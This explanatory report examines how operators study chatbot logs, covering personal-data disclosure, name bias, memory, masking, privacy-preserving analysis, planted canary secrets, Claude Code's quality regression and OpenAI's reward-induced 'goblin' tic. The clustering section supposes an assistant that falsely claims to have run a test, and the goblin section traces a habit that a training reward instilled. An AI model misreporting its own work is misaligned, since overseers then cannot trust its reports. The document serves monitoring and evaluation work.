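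*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), a similar study of 300 people in the United States and four European countries, found personal data in 22% of turns and 35% of conversations. GPT-4o did the labelling, and its labels for personal data were right 79% of the time on a sample that people had also labelled. If that figure applies to the yes-or-no judgement of whether a turn contains personal data, 21% of turns have the wrong label. The true rate could then be anywhere from 1%, if every error was a false alarm, to 43%, if every error was a miss. Errors in both directions would partly cancel, but 22% is still a rough figure.

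| Study | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | Any PII the tool detected, including fictional names | Over 70% of queries |
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | A sensitive topic outside the usual PII categories | Almost 15% of queries |
| Zaman and Garimella | Any of 20 kinds of personal information | 34.5% of messages |
| Karnam and colleagues | Personal data as EU law defines it | 22% of turns, 35% of conversations |

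The donated chat histories are the better evidence, and they suggest that roughly a fifth to a third of messages contain personal information. Much of the remaining difference between the estimates comes from different definitions of personal information, and differences between countries may also contribute.

Disclosures also seem to cluster. If every message had a 34.5% chance of containing personal information, a typical user would disclose something by the second message. In Zaman and Garimella's data, the median user first did so 14% of the way through a history that usually ran to hundreds of messages. Some people or conversations must therefore account for far more than their share. Disclosure continues throughout a history, with nearly as many flagged messages in the second half as in the first.

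People report sharing less personal information than appears in the logs. *PrivacySIM* (2026) draws on a survey in which 277 chatbot users said they seldom shared any. Work and education were among the more common subjects, and credentials, criminal records, religion and politics were among the rarest. This order roughly matches the logs. People may report less because they don't notice some of what they share. Someone who asks for help with a payslip may not think of it as disclosing their income.

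### What a cleaned log still reveals

Companies and researchers often remove identifiers before sharing logs. To test how well this works, Zaman and Garimella deleted the messages flagged for explicit self-description and had Llama 3.3 70B guess 1,057 users' age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages. They scored the guesses with F1, which combines the share of a group's members the model found with the share of its guesses for that group that were right. Out of a perfect score of 1, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket.

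The gender score is less impressive than it looks, because the results for each group imply that the model classified 76% of users correctly, and labelling everyone a man would have been correct for 66%. The model correctly classified 89% of the men but only 50% of the women, often because technical questions led it to classify them as men. Country was easier to infer, partly because Brazilians tended to write in Portuguese. It's unclear whether place names remained in the logs. The paper's introduction says that software removed them, but its methods section describes that software only as a way to count disclosures.

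Even so, deleting what users say about themselves doesn't make a log anonymous, and it also leaves them exposed to wrong guesses. The model placed about half of the Pakistani users in another country, often the United States or Britain, because it associated fluent English and technical skill with the West.

Users who try to hold back may still reveal a lot. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play 240 users with profiles from a US health survey. They told it to treat personal information as private. From the conversations alone, another model could recover 33–41% of the 21 attributes in each profile. All but one conversation exposed at least one sensitive mental-health attribute, though chats about emotional difficulties were almost certain to do so. Real people may hold back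 more, or less, than a model playing them.

### Changing only the name

Logs can't show whether a personal detail changed an answer, because people with different names also ask different things. A paired design avoids this by keeping the request the same and changing only the detail. For a name, it works like this:

1. Write a request with a gap for the name, such as a question about how much to offer a named person for a used car.
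2. Fill the gap with many names from each of two groups, for example 20 names common among Black women and 20 common among white men.
3. Send each version several times and average the suggested prices for each name.
4. Average those figures within each group and subtract one group's average from the other's.
5. Shuffle the names between the groups many times and recalculate the gap, to see how large a gap arises by chance.

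With only one name in each group, thousands of runs could prove that the model treats those two names differently, but not that race or gender is the cause, because one name may also sound older or be more common. Step 5 therefore shuffles whole names rather than single answers. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) collected 300,000 responses from six models run on a user's own machine, which chose between pairs of first names to fill a blank in a sentence. Gender had the largest effect on the choice, followed by age, popularity and race, and the preferences depended heavily on the sentence. The task shows which names a model prefers, but not whether it gives people with those names different advice.

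In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about a named person in scenarios such as buying a car or predicting an election, using 42 prompt templates. The answers systematically disadvantaged names associated with racial minorities and women, and names associated with Black women fared worst. The pattern held across the templates and several models, so the wording of any one prompt is unlikely to explain it.

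The bias shrank when the prompt included a relevant number. When a model is asked what to offer for a car, the name is one of the few clues it has, and a reference price is a better basis for the answer. Qualitative details had inconsistent effects and sometimes widened the gap, so adding just any context isn't a reliable remedy.

In those tests, the name belonged to someone the user was asking about. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) examines the effect of the user's own name, which ChatGPT may store and use in later chats. The researchers argue that this is closer to ordinary use, since people may be more likely to ask a chatbot for help with their own CV than to screen other people's. They gave ChatGPT the same requests under different user names and had a second model compare the answers so that people didn't have to read private chats. In stories, ChatGPT tended to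 give the main character the gender that the user's name suggested. It also used friendlier and simpler language slightly more often for users with names associated with women.

A matching main character may be harmless or even welcome, but simpler language disadvantages someone who wanted a technical explanation. Like replay, the test can't follow an effect through a whole conversation.

The two studies are compatible. Salinas and colleagues chose questions that leave a model room to judge a person, so the biases they found may be much larger than in everyday requests. For example, a name is unlikely to affect the answer to a debugging question. An operator who wants to know the typical effect needs real requests, while one building a price-negotiation tool should test that task. In either case, the gap has to exceed what a harmless rewording causes, and the gap from swapping gender in Yang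 and colleagues' medical questions did not exceed it.

### Details the assistant remembers

ChatGPT's memory feature saves facts from one conversation for use in later ones. An operator whose log contains only the typed text can't explain why two users got different answers to the same question.

Users rarely ask for these entries. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) examined 7,051 memory entries from 766 people, drawn from the same donated histories, and found that only 4.6% followed a request to remember something. They searched the user's preceding message for phrases such as "remember this" in several languages, so they would have missed requests that were worded unusually or made in earlier messages. Even with those included, ChatGPT probably made most entries unasked. The data come from an older version of the feature, and OpenAI has since introduced one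 that builds memories in the background from many conversations.

Zaman and Hoque report that 41% of the entries contained health information, compared with 21% of conversations. The comparison is weak because their categories include details such as age, gender and occupation, which made up 62% of the "health" entries. The model that did the labelling also rated 82% of all entries as posing no privacy risk. The more worrying entries, such as a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough", recorded a passing symptom as a lasting trait. A later answer could then rely on information that is months out of date.

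Zaman and Hoque measured what ChatGPT stored but not how the stored data affected later answers. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which telling a model about a user's mental health changed its safety responses, so an effect is plausible. A paired test would send the same question with the memory entry, without it, and with an unrelated entry of the same length. The third version is needed because any added text can change an answer.

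Some such changes are appropriate. A record of a user's nut allergy should change the recipes an assistant suggests, and a record of an earlier crisis may justify a more careful response to an ambiguous question. As with patients' messages, someone has to decide which details are relevant before counting a changed answer as an error.

### Masking data before sending a prompt

Users and companies can reduce the risk by masking personal data before a prompt leaves their computers. For example, software can replace the name "Maria Lopez" with "Person 1", send the prompt, and put the name back into the answer.

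Masking can fail in two ways. First, the software may miss an identifier. If it catches 95% of them and a document contains ten, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets through (1 − 0.95^10). Second, a message with no identifiers can still be revealing. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) describes 166 real chatbot messages in which users disclosed something about themselves, including some in which a leading detector found no names, addresses or other standard identifiers.

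A combination of ordinary facts can single someone out. Suppose that in a city of a million people, 1.5% are aged 34, 0.3% are nurses and 2% have a certain illness. If these traits are independent, the expected number of 34-year-old nurses with the illness is 1,000,000 × 0.015 × 0.003 × 0.02, or 0.9. A prompt that mentions all three facts may therefore identify one person without naming anyone. To meet a standard called k-anonymity, an analyst makes details vaguer until at least k people fit the description. Changing "34" to "in her thirties" would raise the expected number to roughly nine if each year of age were equally common.

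Hiding personal details in a prompt makes the answer worse when the answer depends on them. Removing a name from a cover letter usually does no harm. Translation into a language such as French is harder, because the correct grammar often depends on whether "Person 1" is a man or a woman. Medical advice may depend on the patient's age and history.

How much masking degrades answers probably varies by model too. None of the medical experiments described earlier tested masking software, but in one, missing clinical details affected Gemini 1.5 Flash more than GPT-4o. A single percentage for masking's effect would therefore be of little use.

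An operator can measure how masking personal data affects answer quality by sending each prompt with and without masking and having a grader score both answers without knowing which is which. The operator then compares the difference in scores with the difference between two unmasked runs. The operator should also break down the results by type of detail, because a loss that comes entirely from hiding ages, for example, is easy to fix by sending an age range.

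### Studying logs without reading them

Masking protects the people who use it, but an operator still has to learn something from everyone else's conversations. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a system that uses AI models to report general patterns across millions of conversations, so that analysts don't have to read them. According to the account in *CLIOPATRA* (2026), it works in stages:

1. A model extracts a short description from each conversation, usually of what the user wanted, and leaves out identifying details.
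2. Software groups descriptions with similar meanings into clusters.
3. The system drops clusters that come from too few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations, and a model summarises the rest.
4. Another model audits each summary for privacy on a scale from 1 (it contains direct identifiers) to 5 (it contains only general details).

A further stage arranges the clusters into a hierarchy for browsing. An analyst might learn from a summary that many people ask for help with tax forms, without seeing anyone's income. Each stage can catch something the previous one missed, but none offers a mathematical guarantee of privacy. *CLIOPATRA* presents an attack that extracts private information from such summaries.

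Differential privacy does offer a guarantee. The idea is that a published result should be almost as likely whether or not any one person's data went into it. Let D and D′ be two versions of a log that differ only in one person's data, let M be the program that produces the result, and let S be any set of possible results. The program is ε-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S].

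A smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 1, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7. If each person adds at most 1 to a count, the program can meet this standard by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. With ε = 1, the noisy count is within 3 of the true count 95% of the time. Noise of this size hardly affects a count of 5,000 but makes a count of 2 meaningless.

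Both approaches make rare behaviour harder to see. Suppose a model misbehaves in three of every 100,000 conversations. A million conversations would contain about 30 cases, so a minimum cluster size of 50 would hide them even if the software grouped them all together. Reaching 50 cases would take about 1.7 million conversations on average.

Clustering would probably scatter the cases anyway, because the descriptions cover what the user wanted rather than what the model did. If the model occasionally falsely claims to have run a test, each case is grouped with thousands of harmless programming requests. Analysts can request a different description, such as whether the assistant made a false claim about its own work, but only if they already suspect the problem.

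Once they do suspect it, a differentially private count may be more useful to them than clusters. With the noise above, the 30 cases would usually come out as a number between 27 and 33, and the grader's false alarms would cause much more error than the noise. But this advantage depends on how often the same person can appear. If one user can contribute up to 100 cases, the noise has to be 100 times larger, which would hide the 30 cases.

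### Fake secrets in two million prompts

These methods control what an operator's own analysts see, but they don't protect against someone who copies the prompts first. Dragos tested for this from July to November 2026 by sending nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each prompt contained unique web links and working credentials, including keys to empty accounts on AWS, Amazon's cloud service.

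Security researchers call such a planted secret a canary. It reveals a leak because it exists in only one place:

1. The researcher creates a new key and records which prompt will carry it, along with the service, the time and any privacy settings.
2. The researcher sends that prompt once.
3. Nobody else has a legitimate reason to know the key, so any attempt to log in with it shows that someone obtained the prompt's contents.
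4. The researcher looks up the key to find out which prompt leaked, when it was sent and through which service.

The team found attackers stealing data from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest breach, attackers took every bait request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tried some of the keys within hours. They almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too, because the providers were processing those alongside the bait.

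Some of the stolen prompts carried a setting called zero data retention, which tells a provider not to keep prompts and answers after processing a request. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language article on the news site anoni.net, reports this for two of the three breaches. The setting limits what the provider itself stores, so it can't stop an intruder from copying requests as they arrive. The article also describes leaks without a break-in, on marketplaces that pass each request to the cheapest seller. Sellers there could switch on logging and read their customers' prompts.

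A used key is stronger evidence of theft than an opened link, because automated systems open links too. The AI company MiniMax said on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some requests, including ones marked for zero retention, and automatically visited some of them. It said it had found no other disclosure of prompts or answers to third parties in the requests it checked. Customers wouldn't expect these visits under a zero-retention setting, but they aren't the same as a criminal trying a stolen password.

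A canary also can't always show who leaked the prompt, because a request may pass through a gateway, a reseller and a host, each of which can see the full text. Sending separate canaries by different routes can narrow down the source. If canaries sent through a reseller leak but those sent straight to the host don't, the reseller is the likelier source.

An unused key is weak evidence that nothing was stolen, because a thief may copy a key and never try it. If attackers use 1% of the keys they steal, a theft of ten prompts has a 10% chance of being detected (1 − 0.99^10), and a theft of 200 has an 87% chance. The experiment therefore needed many prompts, and its count of three breached providers is a minimum. The results don't give a leak rate for AI services in general, because they depend on which services Dragos chose and how often it sent prompts to each.

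Dragos sells security software and services, so it gains when companies worry about such leaks. Its chief research officer wrote its account, *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), whose full title includes the claim that readers' AI supply chain "needs canaries". The industry's response makes the findings more credible. OpenRouter, a gateway, announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. It found no breach of its own systems and linked to notices from three companies, including one from Together AI about prompts that leaked in June and July.

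OpenRouter didn't name the providers it removed, so outsiders can't tell whether they are the three that Dragos found. The company is adapting the canary method to run its own checks continuously. Operators can check their own prompt logs this way by adding a few fake keys and treating any use of one as a breach.

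## One line in Claude Code's instructions

Operators keep prompt logs, despite the risk of leaks, partly to find out why a model's behaviour has changed. Even the company that wrote the prompt can find this hard. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, complained that it had become forgetful and careless. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes the company had made. One was an instruction to write less, which had passed weeks of testing and stayed in the system prompt for four days.

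### Three overlapping changes

Claude Code works through a programming task by making tool calls to read files, edit them and run commands. All three changes were in the software around the model, which assembles the prompt and sets how much the model reasons. They did not affect Anthropic's API, which outside monitors query.

| Change | Purpose | Dates in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default | Shorter waits | 4 March – 7 April | Users found Claude less intelligent |
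| Deletion of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | Faster, cheaper resumption | 26 March – 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn |
| Word limits in the system prompt | Less text from a wordy new model, Opus 4.7 | 16 – 20 April | Worse code |

With the first change, Anthropic deliberately accepted slightly lower intelligence in exchange for much shorter waits, having seen both in its tests of medium effort. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see.

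The second was a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model its own earlier reasoning on each turn, so that the reasons for its edits stay in context. Once a session had been idle for an hour, the bug discarded all but the latest piece of reasoning on every turn. It left the user's messages in place, so an investigator who had logged only the visible conversation could have missed the cause.

### Testing a system prompt line by line

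The third change limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks, saw no decline on its chosen evaluations, and released it alongside Opus 4.7. The limits also applied to the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic doesn't explain why the length limits did harm. A plausible reason is that the text the model writes between tool calls becomes part of its next prompt, so capping that text also limits the notes it can work from.

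Anthropic found the problem through ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see what each contributes. For a system prompt, it works like this:

1. Run a set of tasks with the full prompt.
2. Remove one line and run the same tasks again.
3. Subtract the first score from the second. A positive difference suggests that the line was lowering the score.
4. Put the line back and repeat with the next one.

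Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It didn't name the evaluation or make clear whether 3% means percentage points or a share of the score. Anthropic removed the limits in its next release and concluded that the line had hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes".

A drop of this size is easy to miss. Suppose a model solves 70% of tasks with the old prompt and 67% with the new one. If the two sets of results are independent, you would need nearly 3,800 tasks per prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 500 per prompt, the chance is about 17%. Using the same tasks for both prompts would reduce the number needed.

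Running more evaluations also makes a false drop more likely. If each of 20 evaluations has a 2.5% chance of showing a drop by luck, the chance that at least one does is 40%. The chance that the same evaluation shows a false drop on two models is only about 1%, assuming independent runs, so the matching result on Opus 4.6 and 4.7 makes Anthropic's finding more credible.

Removing lines one at a time can also mislead when lines interact. Suppose a model scores 70 with either of two lines alone and 67 with both. Removing either one restores all three points, so each appears to cause the whole loss. If instead the lines are near-duplicates and either alone lowers the score to 67, removing one changes nothing, so both look harmless. Removing lines in pairs would reveal these interactions, but a prompt with 40 lines has 780 pairs.

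Near-duplicate instructions may have been a concern here. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes a Reddit user who reported that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after 20 April. The user wrote a script to counter their effects, such as a failure to re-read source material, and got better output. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the support is weak because a reminder to re-read the source might improve the work under any prompt.

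### How a fault disappears in an average

Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its own use of Claude Code nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Staff often used different versions from the public, and two unrelated experiments helped hide the deletion bug. One suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested public versions. The bug had already passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test. Finding and confirming its cause took more than a week.

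Each change also reached a different slice of traffic. When a fault affects only one slice, the overall average falls by

share of traffic in the slice × fall within the slice.

The figures below are invented. They show a fault that affects only sessions resumed after an idle hour.

| Sessions | Share of traffic | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resumed after an idle hour | 5% | 80% | 60% |
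| All others | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| Total | 100% | 80% | 79% |

A 20-point fall in the slice becomes a 1-point fall overall. To have an 80% chance of detecting the overall fall, an operator needs about 25,600 sessions from before the change and the same number from after it. Detecting the fall within the slice takes only about 80 sessions from each period, which the operator could find among 1,600 ordinary sessions from that period. A large company has far more sessions than either test needs, but users also bring different work from week to week. If that alone moves the average by a point or two, more data won't distinguish the fault from ordinary variation.

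Some users do most of their work in this small slice of sessions. The developer Simon Willison (2026), in a note also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, estimated that he spent more time prompting in sessions he had left idle than in new ones. With the invented figures, the success rate of someone who did 60% of their work in such sessions would fall by 12 points, while the company's average would fall by one.

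*A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic's report on its 2025 infrastructure faults, gives real slice sizes. A routing error that August initially sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Even if it had ruined all of those answers, the overall success rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point. But about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted before Anthropic fixed the error. At a constant rate of 0.8%, a user would have a 30% chance of being affected after about 45 independent requests. The rate actually rose sharply in late August, and a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Counting affected users as well as affected requests would have given a better idea of the harm.

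The word limits probably applied to a much larger share of sessions than the deletion bug, so a small share of affected sessions can't explain why Anthropic missed their effect. But averaging can also make a drop in one evaluation look small. If one of ten equally weighted evaluations falls by 3 points and the others stay the same, the average falls by 0.3.

The timing of the changes also made comparisons over time harder. Two changes were active together from 26 March to 7 April, and none were active from 10 to 16 April, at least for users who had installed the fix. The word limits then arrived on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7. If the model had raised the success rate by 3 points and the limits had lowered it by 3, a chart of the average would have been flat.

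The remedy is to divide the traffic by model, software version, reasoning effort, system-prompt version and idle time, as OpenAI divided ChatGPT's traffic by personality setting to trace an odd verbal habit. This works only if the operator has recorded the right field, and few people would think to record idle time before knowing about the bug. Someone also has to judge whether the code was good. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which protected those users but slowed the investigation.

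### Criticism of the delay

Before the April report, Anthropic had mostly defended the changes. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that the company had lowered the effort setting in response to complaints about token use and had announced it in a pop-up (Nolan, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, 2026). Anthropic also denied that a shortage of computing power was behind the changes (Axios, *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026).

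Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, made one of the most detailed complaints. Her analysis of 2 April covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, according to VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?*. She found that Claude had begun reading fewer files before editing them and appeared to reason less. Cherny replied that she had probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had hidden the model's reasoning without reducing it. That is a reasonable objection to her estimate of reasoning, but it doesn't explain why Claude read fewer files.

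InfoQ considers her findings a close match for Anthropic's three causes, but the decline she found started in February, before the first of the three changes on 4 March. Opus 4.6 introduced "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how much to reason, in early February, and this may have contributed. Her own projects may also have changed over the period.

After the report, some users said they felt "gaslit" by the earlier replies. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, welcomed the effort but told Fortune that "a month to get this out is crummy" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). Anthropic rejected the charge that it hadn't been open, citing the technical causes it had documented and the fixes it had released. It acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure but said it never degrades its models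 on purpose. It also reset every subscriber's usage limits.

The criticism is fairest for the first change, which lasted 34 days. Anthropic knew what it had changed, so the delay came from its judgement of what users wanted rather than a failure to find the cause. The deletion bug, which lasted 15 days, was hard to reproduce.

The size of the decline is less clear. Kennedy's team measured a 47% drop in code quality, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. This isn't comparable with Anthropic's 3%, which is the effect of prompt wording on one evaluation. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks. Two older Claude models did so in 51% and 50%, so these tests provide little evidence of a recent decline.

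In the Hacker News discussion of *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several users asked Anthropic to announce each change to the system prompt. One asked only for the date of each change, which would be enough for users to mark it in their own logs and compare results from before and after.

### Promised changes and what followed

Anthropic promised several changes to testing and release:

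| Promise | Fault it might have caught |
|---|---|
| Broad evaluations on each model for every system-prompt change, with continued ablation | Word limits |
| Model-specific instructions only for the model they target | Word limits on the two older models |
| More staff on the exact public version | Deletion bug, in part |
| Better automated code review, with access to more of the code | Deletion bug |
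| Longer trial periods and gradual releases for changes that could lower quality | All three |

It also built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit.

Gradual release is probably the most useful of these, as long as Anthropic chooses the first users at random. A change in users' work would then affect both groups alike.

The case for better code review rests on a single retrospective test. Opus 4.7 found the deletion bug when Anthropic gave it the faulty change and the related code, while Opus 4.6 didn't. Anthropic didn't report a false alarm rate. As one Hacker News commenter pointed out, code review can't prevent a poor decision, and two of the three changes were deliberate.

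There was already some reason for doubt, because Anthropic had promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous quality checks on its live systems after the 2025 faults, yet it missed the new problems seven months later. But the earlier faults were in the servers, so checks designed to catch them may not have covered Claude Code's system prompt or sessions left idle for an hour.

By July 2026, Anthropic had acted on some of the promises. In Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said that an owner had to approve every change to the system prompt, and that different models now had different prompts. The team had also begun testing for habits that annoy users, such as stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. Wu answered "We don't have complete confidence" when asked whether the team could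 be sure that a prompt edit improved the product.

That month Anthropic also made a much larger edit, removing more than 80% of the system prompt for its more advanced models, according to its article *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*. Older models kept the full version, which is consistent with the promise to target instructions by model. Anthropic still didn't publish Claude Code's prompts, so Willison had to intercept them to read them.

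Automated review has become more important since then. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reported in October that Claude writes roughly 90% of the team's code and that the team still lacks one of the controls it wants. These accounts describe procedures but don't include results, such as how many harmful prompt edits the new tests have stopped or how quickly Anthropic now reverses those that get through.

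## Counting goblins in ChatGPT's answers

Anthropic could undo its Claude Code changes in a new release because they were all in the software around the model. OpenAI's models had picked up a habit in training of using goblins in their metaphors, which was harder to fix. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company counted the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's traffic, traced most uses to one personality setting, and then found the cause in its training rewards.

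### A word that became more common

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT sounded oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

It's unclear whether these figures count mentions per response or total mentions, which would also grow with traffic. But heavier traffic or longer answers would have raised both words by about the same proportion, so neither can explain why "goblin" rose so much more. The percentages also don't show how common either word was. A 175% rise could take a word from one in 100,000 answers to fewer than three in 100,000, and OpenAI didn't find the level alarming at the time.

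The increase became much larger after the company released GPT-5.4 in March 2026. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, some users complained that "goblin" was turning up in "almost every conversation".

### Dividing traffic by system prompt

ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which changed the tone instructions in the system prompt. For the "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI instructed the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension with playful language. The parts of the prompt that OpenAI has published don't mention goblins or any other creature.

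When OpenAI divided its traffic by personality, Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions. To compare it with everything else, divide each group's share of mentions by its share of responses:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78

Goblins therefore came up about 78 times as often per response under the Nerdy setting as elsewhere. A user who chose that setting might see them often, while most users rarely did.

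PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives the changes between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for each personality, taken from OpenAI's chart:

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions | GPT-5.4 as a multiple of GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient, Professional | Fell | Below 1 |

The more playful settings had the larger increases. OpenAI argued that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly.

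Splitting the mentions by setting would probably have revealed much less a version earlier, with GPT-5.2. Suppose GPT-5.4 produced 100 goblin mentions, 67 under Nerdy and 33 elsewhere. If each setting's share of traffic had stayed the same and mentions outside Nerdy had risen by Default's 64%, GPT-5.2 would have produced about 22 mentions in the same number of responses, fewer than two under Nerdy. Nerdy would then have accounted for about 8% of GPT-5.2's mentions but more than four-fifths of the later increase. This small slice changed so much that it drove the average up, unlike in the Claude Code example, where a serious fault in a small slice barely moved the average.

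Users chose the setting themselves, so the gap between settings can't prove that the system prompt was responsible. People who like fantasy games may be more likely both to pick Nerdy and to ask about goblins. That could explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain a fortyfold rise within one setting over two model versions. Sending identical requests with and without the Nerdy prompt would show whether the prompt was responsible.

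### How a reward became a habit

OpenAI could tell from the traffic counts where to look, but it had to examine how it trained its models to learn why a request for playfulness produced goblins in particular.

The relevant stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same training task that didn't. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

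OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets it checked or how much higher the scores were. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with higher scores for the creatures in 16 of them. A fair coin tossed 21 times comes up heads at least 16 times only about 1.3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation even with so few datasets.

The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, yet goblins were also becoming more common without it. OpenAI's explanation is a feedback loop:

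1. Training rewards a playful style under the Nerdy prompt.
2. Some of the rewarded answers mention a goblin.
3. The model then mentions goblins more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. OpenAI reuses answers written by its models in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples.
5. The model becomes still more likely to mention goblins, including in other settings.

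OpenAI gives evidence for several of these steps. It found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, and that the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins. But it doesn't report retraining a model without the reward or without the reused examples, which would show how much each contributed. The nearly equal rises in training are also hard to reconcile with the traffic figures, where mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy and 64% under Default. Other stages of training may have limited the habit in the default setting, but OpenAI doesn't discuss the difference.

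An outside experiment suggests that the reused examples may have mattered a great deal. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on answers that all mentioned goblins, using a fixed system prompt each time. One prompt was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy instructions. They measured how often the models mentioned goblins under that prompt and under others.

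Training only under the Nerdy line mostly confined the habit to that line, where the mention rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than under other prompts. The result was very different when the model had first learned the habit with no system prompt. The table gives averages for three training prompts.

| Training on goblin answers | Mentions under the training prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
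|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under a specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt, then under a specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training under a specific prompt raised mentions elsewhere by about 22 points if the model already had the habit, but left them near zero if it didn't. If larger models behave the same way, even a few goblins in ChatGPT's general training examples could have helped Nerdy training spread more of them. The comparison with OpenAI is loose, though, because Zhao and colleagues used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and taught the habit by imitation, while OpenAI's reward favoured it only indirectly.

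### The remedies and their effect

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Based on the traffic shares, we would expect mentions to fall by about two-thirds if Nerdy's users moved to other settings and got the same kind of answers as everyone else. Changing the Nerdy prompt would not remove the remaining third. Goblin mentions no longer depended on that prompt, because GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4.

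The company also removed the reward and filtered training data containing creature words. Its search had also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a filter that removes every mention of a creature would also remove some good answers.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, propose two measures that keep this distinction:

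- Incidence = responses containing the expression ÷ all responses
- Unwarranted incidence = responses in which at least one use is unnecessary or inappropriate ÷ all responses

Suppose 40 of 1,000 answers mention frogs and 36 of those are about biology or cooking. The incidence is 4%, but the unwarranted incidence is at most 0.4%. Software can count the mentions, but a person or a grader has to judge in context whether each one is warranted.

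These fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees testing it in Codex noticed the goblins at once, and the company added an instruction to the system prompt. The instruction, which Willison (2026) quoted on 28 April, forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. It appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*.

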